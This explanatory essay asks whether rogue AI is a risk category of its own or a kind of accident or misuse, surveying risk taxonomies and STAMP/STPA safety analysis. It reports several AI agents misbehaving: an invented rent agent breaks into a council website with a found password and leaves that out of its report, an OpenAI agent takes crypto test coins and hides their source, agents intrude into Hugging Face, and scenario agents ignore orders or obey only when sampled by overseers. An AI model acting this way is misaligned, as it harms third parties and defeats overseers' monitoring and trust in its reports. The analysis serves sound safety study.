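# Is rogue AI a distinct risk, or a kind of accident or misuse?

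## What do "accident", "misuse" and "rogue AI" mean?

"Rogue AI" is a common name for an AI system that does things its makers and users never authorised. In 2026 companies and journalists applied the term to real events, including one in July when systems that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. People disagree about whether rogue AI is a distinct risk. The older approach is to divide the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) already described this approach as the prevailing one in *Thinking About Risks From AI*.

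In an invented case, a small research firm asks an AI agent to collect public rent data from every town council in a region. One council keeps its table behind a login page. The agent searches the web, finds a staff password in an old document, logs in and copies the table. The firm receives a complete spreadsheet, with no note of how the agent obtained that council's data. The council discovers the intrusion, takes its website down for two days and pays for a security review.

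The firm's manager calls this an accident. She wanted rent figures and would have accepted a gap in the table, and nobody at her firm or at the company that built the agent meant the council any harm. The council's web officer calls it misuse because somebody sent a powerful tool onto the internet without limits, and the tool broke into his server. A safety researcher calls it a rogue AI because no person found the password, typed it in or decided that a login page was an obstacle to get round. All three have the facts right, but they disagree about which fact the label should be based on.

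### The basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and tools and chooses its own steps towards the goal. The dispute over rogue AI is about this choice of steps. A chatbot asked about a trip lists some flights, while an agent with a browser and a payment card can compare fares, book a seat and try another airline if the booking fails. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents similarly and adds that they work with little or no human oversight. In Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, says that people set the goals and supply the means, and the agent decides how to reach the goals.

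An accident is harm that no person intended. For example, a delivery robot might misjudge a kerb and knock over a cyclist. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for technical research in the field, used the word for unintended and harmful behaviour of machine-learning systems, which can occur when designers specify the wrong objective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also uses "accidental" to mean that the harm was unintended, not that the system acted at random or that every component failed. A system can cause an accident while doing exactly what its training rewarded.

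Misuse is harm that a person wanted and used an AI system to cause. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of a hacker who gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Engineers and lawyers also use the word more broadly. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) includes accidental as well as malicious misuse, and quotes the draft EU AI Act on "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. The council's web officer might call the break-in misuse in this wider sense if the developer's instructions warned against letting the agent roam the web unsupervised, but it wasn't misuse in the narrower sense, since nobody wanted it. The narrower sense is more useful for a comparison with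 rogue AI because it separates out the cases in which a person wanted the harm.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developer or user intended. For example, a customer-service agent rewarded for closing complaints quickly may learn to close them unread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) allows the relevant intentions to be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The choice matters because an agent that faithfully helps a fraudster is aligned with its user but misaligned with nearly everybody else. Misalignment is a property of a system, while accidents and misuse are events, so a misaligned system may never hurt anyone. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that people might keep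 even an unaligned system under control with enough safeguards, which are barriers meant to prevent harm, such as training the system to refuse harmful requests, isolating it in a test environment or monitoring it.

A rogue AI is an AI agent that pursues a goal, or uses means, that neither its developer nor its user authorised, and does so through a series of steps it chooses. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) describes an agent that published an article attacking a software engineer after he rejected code it had submitted to his project. This case fits the definition if no person told the agent to write the article.

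The words "ends or means" make this definition broader than the one in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which covers systems that pursue goals against our interests. The rent agent is probably not rogue under that narrower definition, because its goal was the firm's and only the means were its own. The same difference matters in the argument over the incidents of 2026. According to the Indian Express, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the agents in those incidents were still trying to complete tasks people had given them, and see little evidence that they had persistent goals of their own. If "rogue" applies only to systems with alien goals, almost none so far would qualify.

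Others want to drop the word "rogue". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that a model's outputs result from human processes and decisions, and that talk of rogue agents draws investigators away from those decisions. Defining the term by authorisation meets part of this objection, because an investigator can examine instructions and permissions to see whether anyone authorised a step, without assuming the software has a will. It doesn't meet the whole objection, because people also decide how clearly to set the limits. Degioanni's remark that agents fill in the blanks people leave for them applies to the rent agent, whose instructions never mentioned passwords. Most people would read "collect public figures" as excluding a break-in, but many real instructions are vaguer, which makes it hard to tell an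 unauthorised step from a bad guess.

Loss of control is an outcome in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, whatever the cause. It can happen without a rogue agent. For example, a port might hand its crane scheduling to an AI system and discover years later that none of its staff can run the cranes without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of over-reliance "passive loss of control". According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), disruption alone can even cause people to lose control without an AI system gaining it. Rogue AI also doesn't always lead to loss of control, since an engineer might shut down a rogue agent after ten minutes.

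Writers define loss of control differently. Bengio and his co-authors use the term only when there is no clear path to regaining control. Uuk and colleagues describe a three-degree scale from earlier work: deviation, where the harm is small and easy to interrupt; bounded loss of control, where it is severe but people can still interrupt it; and strict loss of control, where it is severe and hard to interrupt. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told an audience that significant loss-of-control events were already happening. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that the same incidents show humans losing control of AI, because people could still intervene. Some of that disagreement is about the facts, but a fair amount is about where on the scale the phrase begins to apply.

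Structural risk arises from incentives and competition, with no single malicious or careless act behind it. If customers abandon data-gathering agents that stop at login pages, agents that bypass those pages will spread, even though no seller set out to build an agent that breaks in. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of Europe's railways before the First World War. On one reading, which historians still debate, the railways' interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so helped to widen the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest identifying a structural risk by asking whether the danger would have stayed about the same if one person had behaved better.

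### Four questions to ask about a harm

"Accident" causes the most trouble of these words because many listeners take it to mean more than a lack of intent. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future), complained that the word makes a disaster sound unpredictable when the risk was obvious and the people in charge did not take it seriously enough. Several readers answered that the word doesn't imply this in ordinary English. The researcher Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and drives through the front door of a shop, which would be both an accident and entirely his fault. He also recalled that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Another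 reader, Olivier Coutu, replied that road-safety specialists are giving up the word because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Since people use the word both ways, it is safer to ask separately about intent, foresight and blame.

Did any person want the harm? A person wants a harm if they aim at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Some sources use a broader standard. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks described in other publications, counts a harm as intentional when it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and Krueger similarly held that a known side-effect is not an accident. By that standard, a company that expects its agent to sometimes break locks, and sells it anyway, has caused the break-ins intentionally. This view has some merit, but it groups the company with a burglar who hires the agent to break locks. It seems better to say that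 the company foresaw the break-ins and deserves blame for them, but did not want them.

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would have expected that kind of harm, even without knowing the details. Nobody could have guessed which council's password the rent agent would find. But whether a developer should have expected an agent with web access to run into locked pages, and some agents to try to get in, depends on the evidence available at the time. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Live Science. Some of the tasks had configuration errors that made the intended route difficult or impossible, and some agents then looked for another way. These were tests of hacking ability, so the rate is weak evidence of how often an agent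 that collects rents would do the same. Still, a developer who has read the result can't reasonably call the break-in at the council a surprise, though it might have been one in 2022.

Blame depends on what somebody ought to have done and didn't, so foresight alone doesn't settle it. A surgeon may foresee a complication, take every precaution, and do nothing wrong when it occurs. In the rent case, the precautions were easy. The developer could have built in a block on entering passwords that the user had not supplied, or the firm could have given an instruction to stop at login pages. The council had also left a staff password in a public document.

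We can also ask whether the system chose the harmful step as a means to something. This question makes sense only for agents, because it assumes that the system selects its own steps. We can answer it without a theory of machine minds by checking whether the step advanced the task, whether the agent had an alternative (such as stopping and reporting the obstacle), and whether its record of the work includes a comparison of the two.

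Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes an unusually clear case. In June 2026 an OpenAI research model needed test coins, which have no monetary value, to deploy a program on a practice version of the Ethereum network. It couldn't get any from the usual free sources, so it wrote a script that derived accounts from publicly known recovery phrases, the strings of words that unlock a wallet. The script found 362 wallet addresses, and the agent picked an account with enough funds. It reasoned about whether using the coins was ethical, concluded that such funds were "effectively abandoned", and spent them. Its final report left out where the coins had come from. The loss was trivial, but the agent took the coins as a step towards its goal, after considering whether it should.

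An agent that chooses a harmful step as a means to an end is not necessarily rogue, since somebody may have authorised the step. Fortune (2026) quotes the view that Anthropic's agents, in one incident, "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". If that is right, the harm came from the instructions or the set-up.

The table applies these questions to four simple cases. In the database case, an agent told to delete test data mistakes the live database for a test copy.

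| Case | Did any person want the harm? | Could anyone have foreseen it? | Is anyone to blame? | Did the system choose the harmful step as a means? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A braking fault in a self-driving car | No | Yes, in kind: brakes sometimes fail | Depends on how the maker tested and maintained the brakes | No: the failure served no goal |
| A criminal uses AI to write malware | Yes, the criminal did | Yes, in kind | The criminal; perhaps also a developer with weak safeguards | No: the criminal chose it |
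| An agent deletes a database by mistake | No | Yes, in kind | Probably whoever gave it the power to delete without a backup | No: it chose to delete, but losing live data did nothing for the task |
| The rent agent breaks into a council website | No | Yes, in kind, at least by 2026 | Open to argument: developer, firm, or both | Yes: the break-in got it the figures |

Even the braking fault is less simple than it looks. After an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe summarise, found that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Nobody wanted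 a death, but people were still to blame, and the pressures they worked under were a structural risk.

The last two agents in the table differ only in the final column. Nobody wanted either harm, people could have foreseen both kinds of harm, and in both cases the blame falls on whoever gave the agent too much access with too few limits. Better information would have prevented the database deletion, since an agent that knew the data was live would have had no reason to delete it. The rent agent didn't lack information. It reached a login page and went looking for a password, so the remedy has to be either a change in what the agent will do to finish a job or a barrier it can't get past. People who think rogue AI is a separate danger base their case on this difference. Sceptics can reply that a sensible limit on access would have stopped both agents, whatever was going on inside them.

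Risk estimates depend on how an incident is classified because different causes call for different evidence and remedies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) pairs intentional harm with measures such as customer checks and stronger model security, and unintentional harm with accountability and the analysis of past failures. An agent that chooses a break-in as a means also calls for tests of what agents do when something blocks their task. Classification also affects reporting duties because rules name particular kinds of event or risk. For example, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess, and a company that records a break-in as a software fault may never count it as loss of control. Liability depends on classification too, because criminal liability often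 depends on knowledge and intent. An AI system is not a legal person, so a court considering a case about a rogue agent must still look for a human or a company whose choices it can judge.

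## Where do published classifications put rogue AI?

Published classifications differ on whether an AI agent that causes harm nobody ordered is an accident, a malfunction, a case of misalignment or a category of its own. This is mostly because they sort risks by different criteria. Disagreement about how such agents behave explains little of the difference.

### From one category to four

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) covers only accidents and sorts them by where the design went wrong. The designers might choose the wrong objective, choose a good one that is impractical to check often, or build a system that does damage while it is still learning. In the paper's running example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. Nobody asked for that, and it serves the reward, so it comes close to what people now call rogue behaviour, but the paper treats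 it as an accident.

By 2019, accident and misuse were the two standard categories of AI risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both focus attention on the last step before the harm, which is either a person misusing the technology or a system behaving in an unintended way. Remedies then target that step too, by changing the malicious person's motives or access, or by finding a more careful engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also consider structure, meaning causes earlier in the chain, which can contribute to accidents and misuse alike. Structure also covers cases in which no system misbehaves. For example, if AI made it easier to track a country's missile submarines, that country might fear losing its ability to strike back and escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Under this scheme a rogue agent counts as an accident, because the last step is a system doing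 something unintended. Any commercial pressure to release the agent early would be a structural cause of the same event.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, gave rogue AI its own category in 2023. The paper pairs each of its four categories with a kind of cause: intentional for malicious use, environmental for an AI race between companies or states, accidental for failures of organisations, and internal for rogue AIs, where the danger comes from the system itself and the difficulty of controlling it. This changes the category of the cleaning robot that blinds itself. In 2016 its behaviour was "reward hacking", a type of accident. In the 2023 paper, much the same mechanism is called "proxy gaming" and is one of the routes to a rogue AI, while "accidental" refers to organisations with poor safety practices. The category changed because the 2023 paper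 classifies risks by where the cause lies, whereas the older label depended on whether anybody meant the harm.

The four causes can also overlap, because "intentional" and "accidental" describe what people had in mind, while "environmental" and "internal" describe where a cause is located. If a company under pressure from rivals skips half its tests and releases an agent that deceives its monitors, the environmental, accidental and internal causes are all present.

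Also in 2023, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell published *TASRA*, which classifies society-wide risks by accountability, meaning whose actions led to the risk, whether those people were acting as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. In the first of its six types, "diffusion of responsibility", nobody in particular is accountable for the technology. In the second, an AI system has a much bigger effect than its makers expected, as when a prototype leaks from a laboratory, and in the third it has a worse effect than they expected. In the fourth, "wilful indifference", the makers knowingly allow harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. The last two are weaponisation by criminals and by states.

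Critch and Russell's questions are about people, so none of the six types is for the AI system itself. A rogue AI would go into one of the first four types, depending on what its makers knew and did. This should suit people who think the phrase "rogue AI" hides corporate failures. The drawback is that two agents with identical behaviour can belong to different types because one developer read its test results and the other never ran the tests. That difference might decide a court case, but it is of little use to an engineer who has to change what the agent does.

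### The current schemes

The journal version of *The AI risk repository*, which a team led from MIT published in March 2026, covers 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications. The team couldn't merge the categories into one system because, as an earlier edition explains, a heading such as "diffusion of responsibility" doesn't correspond to one such as "misuse" or "noisy training data". They therefore built two systems, one that sorts risks by cause and another that sorts them by the kind of hazard or harm.

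The causal system has three axes: the entity whose decision or action causes the risk (human or AI), whether the result was intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The earlier edition, from 2025, gives the share of its 1,612 catalogued risks in each combination. The table shows the shares for risks that arise after deployment.

| Cause of the risk | Intentional | Unintentional | Intent not specified |
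|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 18% | 5% | 3% |
| AI | 5% | 15% | 9% |
| Other or unclear | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Another 13% of the risks arise before deployment, and 25% have no single or stated time. No combination in either group contains more than 7%. The two largest cells in the table correspond roughly to misuse (human, intentional) and accident (AI, unintentional), but together they contain only a third of the risks. Rogue AI fits most naturally in the cell for intentional action by an AI system, which contains 5%. Including the intentional AI risks with no single or stated time raises this to 8%, about a fifth of all the risks attributed to AI.

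These figures count how often documents list a kind of risk, not how often the harm occurs or how bad it is. They also depend on wording, because the compilers coded each risk as its source presented it. The repository classes a risk as "intentional" if the outcome was expected, but doesn't specify whose expectation counts. When the rent agent went looking for a password, it expected to gain access to the council's table, but the firm didn't expect the break-in. The event would fall in the 5% cell if a document described it from the agent's side, and in the 15% cell if the document took the firm's side. The journal version of *The AI risk repository* acknowledges that the compilers haven't tested whether outsiders can use the categories reliably.

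The journal version also places 21% of the coded risks in a residual class, for risks whose cause is ambiguous or lies in the interaction between people and AI systems. Damage that results when an agent fills a gap in vague instructions arguably belongs there, since neither the instructions nor the agent would have caused it alone.

The repository's other system sorts risks by hazard and harm. Its closest match for rogue AI is a subdomain called "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The description covers any AI system that acts against the goals of its designers or users, including by reward hacking. The title is narrower, since it suggests a system with alien aims, and the rent agent had none. The subdomain is part of a domain of failures and limitations, which also includes a lack of capability or robustness.

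The *International AI Safety Report* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its first edition, in January 2025, classed loss of control as a malfunction, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still does, alongside "reliability challenges". But loss of control also overlaps with the other two categories. According to the section on loss of control, somebody might direct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or from a belief that people should have less of it. Classified by cause, that would be malicious use. Passive loss of control appears partly under systemic risks.

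There is also a gap between the two kinds of malfunction, reliability failures and loss of control. Because the report reserves "loss of control" for the most severe scenarios, it refers readers to the section on reliability for present-day systems that behave in unintended ways. But that section is mostly about incompetence, such as invented legal precedents, failed arithmetic and confusion between agents. It also covers agents that attackers hijack by hiding instructions in a web page, but in those cases a person intended the harm. An agent that competently breaks into a website without being told to, and that people can easily stop, fits neither section well. The report's own example of existing misalignment, a chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and expose them, appears under loss of control even though nobody lost control of the chatbot.

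Other recent schemes separate rogue AI from accidents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by who or what is primarily responsible: people for misuse, AI systems for misalignment, and interactions within society for systemic risks. It treats accidents, like competitive pressure and corporate indifference, as a "risk amplifier" that makes every other risk more likely and more severe. The 2025 framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI has four types of risk, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025): misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind also separate misalignment from mistakes. The accident category included rogue behaviour in 2016, but by 2025 these schemes either listed accidents separately from rogue AI or did not count them as a category of risk.

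| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where a rogue AI lands | What falls between the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | The point at which the design went wrong | Accident | Harm that a person wanted; pressure from competitors |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | The last step before the harm, then the incentives behind it | Accident, often with structural causes | A last step that a careless user and a resourceful agent share |
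| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | The kind of cause | Rogue AIs, with an internal cause | A rushed, badly tested agent that deceives its monitors |
| Critch and Russell | Which people are accountable, and whether they acted deliberately | One of four types, depending on its makers | The difference between an agent that blunders and one that chooses the harmful step |
| *The AI risk repository*, causal system | Entity, intent and timing | AI, with the intent depending on the source's wording | Vague instructions combined with a resourceful agent |
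| *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the 2025 edition | Malice, failure of the system, or effects on society | Malfunctions; under loss of control only in severe cases | A competent break-in that people can still stop |
| Grey and Segerie | Who or what bears primary responsibility | Misalignment | Accidents, which count only as an amplifier |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | A mixture of causes and outcomes | Probably loss of control | A rogue agent that an engineer stops within minutes |

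### Causes, properties and outcomes

Many of the apparent contradictions between classifications arise because their terms describe different things. Misuse is a cause of harm, misalignment is a property of a system, and loss of control is an outcome, so all three can apply to the same event. Similarly, an insurer can record that a warehouse fire was arson, that the building had flammable cladding and that it was a total loss.

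The same goes for AI. A man might remove the safety training from a model, tell it to copy itself onto as many servers as it can, and later find that nobody can stop it. The event began as misuse, and its outcome is loss of control. The system is misaligned with nearly everyone, and with the man too once it ignores his order to stop. "Rogue AI" describes a fourth aspect, the agent's conduct. The copying wasn't rogue at first, because the man had asked for it, but it became rogue when the agent continued after he told it to stop.

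The headings in a classification depend on what it sorts by, which limits what either side can prove by citing one. Hendrycks and his co-authors gave rogue AI a separate heading because they sorted by kind of cause, so the heading alone is not evidence that the danger needs separate treatment. The lack of a heading in *TASRA* is not evidence against separate treatment either, because *TASRA* sorts by which people are accountable, and that leaves out software. Sorting by whether anybody wanted the harm makes most rogue AIs accidents by definition, so that result does not depend on evidence from incidents.

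A classification can avoid putting each risk in a single category by describing its attributes instead. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses seven, including intent, the entity involved and how far the harm reaches. An investigator could then record that an AI system took the harmful step and that no person wanted the result, without deciding which fact should determine the event's label. This would be more informative than a single label, though a reporting form or an insurance policy may still require one.

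Loss of control is the outcome people most often confuse with rogue AI, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* goes furthest in separating the two. The paper argues that people write about losing control without first explaining what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come true anyway, such as the sun rising, don't count, and neither do goals that depend on luck, such as winning a lottery.

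On this account, people need four things to have control. They must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop in which they observe the situation, decide what to do and act. They need enough capacity and flexibility to cope with disturbances, which the paper calls "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics. And the parts of whatever system they are running must have goals sufficiently aligned with their own. People can lose control if any one of these fails, and only the last failure resembles the usual story of a misaligned AI.

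People can lose control in this way without any AI gaining it. One of the paper's examples is a court swamped with fake evidence that people have generated with AI. If the judges can't sort real evidence from fake in time, the court can no longer reliably do its job, even though no AI has taken it over or pursued any aim against it. The paper contrasts losses of this kind with cases of misaligned goals, such as a lorry driver who steals the goods he was meant to deliver. The company loses control of the delivery to the driver, much as people would lose control to a rogue agent.

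The paper adds that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. In the case of the rent agent, the firm wanted a complete spreadsheet and got one, so at that level it never lost control. But it presumably also wanted to stay within the law, and there it failed. The council, which had no part in the task, lost the use of its website for two days. There are therefore at least three answers to whether this was a loss of control, and none of them settles whether the agent was rogue.

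This definition is so broad that it covers a heating system that can't keep a room warm in a blizzard, and the paper accepts that the potential for losing control in this sense has existed for a long time. The term would give little help to a safety team deciding when to shut down a model. The team would still need a severity scale like the three-level one that Uuk and colleagues describe.

Even within a single framework, one failure can have two accurate descriptions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* uses the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. One description is that the seal lacked the capacity to cope with the cold, which suggests changing the seal. The other is that the goal of launching quickly conflicted with the goal of launching safely, since the official inquiry found that NASA had ignored warnings about the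 seal and was under political pressure to fly often. That description suggests changing the schedule. Similarly, if an agent breaks into a website to finish a job, we could say that the barrier was too weak for the agent, or that the developer had trained it to care about finishing and not about how.

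## Is a rogue AI an accident?

The simplest argument that a rogue AI is an accident is that nobody wanted the harm, as the firm's manager said about the rent agent's break-in. On this view, it makes no difference how the agent did it. Finding and using a password takes more steps than knocking over a cyclist, but the people responsible would rather neither had happened.

*Proposal*, a post on an online forum, recommends describing even the worst case, in which an AI system kills everybody while pursuing some goal, as an accident from operating heavy machinery. One reason it gives is that newcomers who hear of "existential risk" from AI tend to assume that somebody would use AI as a weapon. If they hear "accident" instead, they can think of car crashes and factory injuries, and start asking sensible questions about testing.

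The post's other reasons matter more for policy. A factory owner can't justify an unguarded machine by citing an expert's safety plan, his own good intentions, or the chance that workers in a rival country will be injured too. Society expects him to manage the risk, and the writer wants it to expect the same of AI developers. The comparison with machinery also discourages people from assuming that an AI system has human motives. The word has another advantage that isn't among the post's reasons. It puts small and large failures on one scale, so a person who finds talk of extinction far-fetched can still agree that agents shouldn't delete databases or break into websites.

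One reader of the post liked the proposal but pointed out that "accident" suggests a departure from a normally safe course, whereas many safety researchers think advanced AI will behave harmfully unless people work hard to prevent it. Another thought the situation would be closer to a war, because although the system's release might be an accident, people would then face a powerful opponent that chose its actions. This is a fair point about what happens after the release, but it doesn't show that "accident" is the wrong word. If a zookeeper forgets to lock a gate and a tiger kills a visitor, most people would call the death an accident and start by investigating the gate, though they would also need to understand how tigers behave.

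### Accidents without a broken part

In everyday speech, an accident usually involves something breaking or somebody making a mistake. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which an accident requires neither. In this model, a system is safe as long as its controls keep it within certain limits, known as safety constraints, and an accident happens when the controls fail to enforce them.

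An accident can happen even when every part works as designed. In *Why failure-based thinking is not enough for AI safety*, Sean Fillingham gives the example of an agent that manages a workflow. The model, its tools, the permissions system and the human oversight all function properly, but they combine to produce a harmful result under conditions that the designers didn't fully anticipate. The rent case is similar. The council's login page required a password and accepted a valid one, the agent searched the web as it was built to do, and the firm's settings allowed it to. But the system had no control that enforced the rule against entering without permission.

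*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), which Fillingham also co-wrote, applies the model to AI. It uses the model's four-step companion method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Its worked example is an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspected terrorists' chats and flag any bomb plots.

The analyst first names the loss to prevent, here a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard that could lead to it, an unidentified bomb threat.

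The next step is to map who controls what. The agent reads the chats and flags suspicious ones to a human intelligence officer. Human overseers check samples of both flagged and unflagged chats, and compare the flags with threats they know about from other sources. If they are dissatisfied, they can retrain the agent, change its instructions, add or remove search terms, or take it out of service. They base these decisions on a "process model", their understanding of what the agent is doing and how well.

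The third step of STPA is to list the ways a control action could be unsafe, which fall into four types. The table gives the examples from the chat-monitoring case and adds some for the rent agent.

| What goes wrong with the control action | Chat-monitoring agent | Rent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | Overseers leave an inadequate agent in service | Nobody tells the agent to stop at login pages |
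| Somebody takes it when it isn't needed | Overseers update an agent that was working, and introduce errors | The firm opens the whole web to an agent that needed only a list of public pages |
| It comes at the wrong time | Overseers withdraw the agent too late | The developer's monitor reports the login after the agent has copied the table |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | Overseers withdraw the agent, wrongly decide that it is safe and reinstate it | The firm pauses the agent after a complaint, then restarts it before anyone knows how it got in |

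Finally, the analyst asks why an unsafe action might occur. In one of the paper's scenarios, the overseers order the agent to flag every chat that contains a particular term. The agent works out that this would produce more false alarms than the human officers could screen, so it ignores the order. The overseers think this is a fault and force it to comply. The officers then have too many chats to read and are more likely to miss a real plot. No component has broken, but the overseers had a mistaken process model because they didn't know why the agent had ignored the order.

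Although obeying would have been more dangerous, the agent in this scenario is rogue because it chose to disregard an instruction. Agents in other scenarios in the paper behave worse. One learned in training to value privacy, and it withholds flags that would identify people. Another can predict which chats the overseers will sample, and follows its instructions only in those. Barrett and colleagues treat all of these cases, like a miscalculated error rate or a slow software update, as reasons the overseers might fail to keep the system within its limits.

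This greatly strengthens the case for calling rogue AI an accident. It answers the objection that the agent was working properly and pursuing a goal competently, because an accident under STAMP doesn't require a malfunction. But the paper does not attempt to address alignment, so its analysis treats an agent's wrong goals as a possible cause without explaining how the agent came to have them. The detailed study also leaves out interactions between several agents, as well as the managers and regulators above the overseers. The paper leaves open whether the method would work for AI systems far more capable than people. Analysts have already applied STPA to companies, in which one chief executive controls an organisation that is collectively much more capable than he is, but the paper notes that AI systems may differ from organisations in their speed and in the scale on which they can deceive.

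### Does the word excuse anybody?

Krueger argued in 2023 that "accident" makes an obvious risk sound unpredictable, but he objected mainly to pairing the word with "misuse". If every disaster has to be one or the other, a disaster that nobody wanted becomes an accident, and he thought this label absolved the people who built the technology. "Misuse" doesn't fit either, because it suggests that someone intended the disaster. Krueger expected the truth to lie between the two. Hardly anybody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit, and competition encourages them to. He compared the problem to climate change.

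Rohin Shah, later lead author on Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, replied that the word "accident" tends to invite blame when a company has released a product. People call the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and also hold Boeing responsible. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that "accident" would lead people to think developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives would keep pushing them to be less careful.

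Steven Byrnes, who gave the example of the driver with his eyes shut in the same thread, argued that people need some word for the distinction. In his experience, newcomers keep assuming that an AI catastrophe can happen only if somebody wants it, however often he tells them otherwise. He suggested replacing "accident" throughout a text with a phrase such as "incident that the people who started the system didn't want", and asked whether Krueger would still object. Krueger thought the replacement would cause confusion, because writers who use "accident" often reason as if it meant that nobody could have foreseen the event.

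The two did agree that accident and misuse don't cover every catastrophe. Byrnes imagined two countries at war, each telling an AI system to win even if bystanders die, and together the systems kill everyone. Both systems did what their generals asked, so he wouldn't call it an accident, and he wouldn't necessarily call it misuse either.

Rob Bensinger thought "accident" sounds too minor, like breaking a plate, but he preferred it to "recklessness", which another reader had suggested. He thought researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was meant for somebody else, and the discussion would turn to the psychology of developers when it should be about the properties of the AI. He also counted it as an accident if a would-be dictator builds an AI system and fails to align it. The dictator has bad intentions, but he can't get the system to carry them out, so the result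 looks much like any other accident.

The Uber crash of 2018, in which engineers had disabled the emergency brake partly so that the car wouldn't look bad beside its competitors, is a useful test of these positions. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post written with Jess Whittlestone, uses it as an example of a risk with structural causes. The post adds that one could also describe it well as an accident, because, along with those causes, there was "some incompetence" on the engineers' part. A commenter protested that the engineers must have realised the change would probably make the car less safe, and had put appearances first. The reply largely conceded this, and said that "partly" an accident would be a better description. A separate comment recommended a scale of fault from the law:

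- intent;
- oblique intent, meaning a known side effect;
- recklessness, meaning a known chance of a side effect;
- negligence, where the person should have known of the chance;
- accident, where nobody could have expected the person to know.

On this scale, the Uber crash was probably recklessness, or at least negligence, and not an accident. It was still an accident in the engineers' sense, because nobody wanted a death, so Shah and Byrnes are right that people can use the word without excusing anyone. Krueger's worry also has some merit, because a company that thought of the crash only as an accident might retrain its engineers and leave the pressure on them unchanged, although the post does name the incentives as well as the incompetence.

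Leveson's kind of analysis would make that mistake less likely, because it covers who had the power to disable the brake, what they knew and who was supposed to check. But we can't learn from the crash whether anything is special about rogue AI, because the car had no part in the decision to disable its brake.

### The case for "AI model hazards"

Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer, Adam Pickersgill and Mihir Kshirsagar defend a version of the accident view that doesn't excuse the company. In an article of November 2026 and a longer report from Princeton, they replace "rogue" and "misaligned" agents with "AI model hazards". By this they mean conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards, for which a company can be held accountable. They want investigators to begin with the environment the company designed and the decisions its managers made. They argue that an investigator who begins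 with the model's behaviour may end up making the company's defence, because the event will then look novel and impossible to anticipate.

Nguyen and her co-authors use the Hugging Face intrusion as their example, and see no evidence that the agents were impossible to control. OpenAI's staff saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, let the tests go on after further alerts, and were still finding a model running in late July. The company had also deliberately loosened its rules for some of the work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", the kind of language Nguyen and her co-authors object to, but it also acknowledges that the models operated under reduced safeguards.

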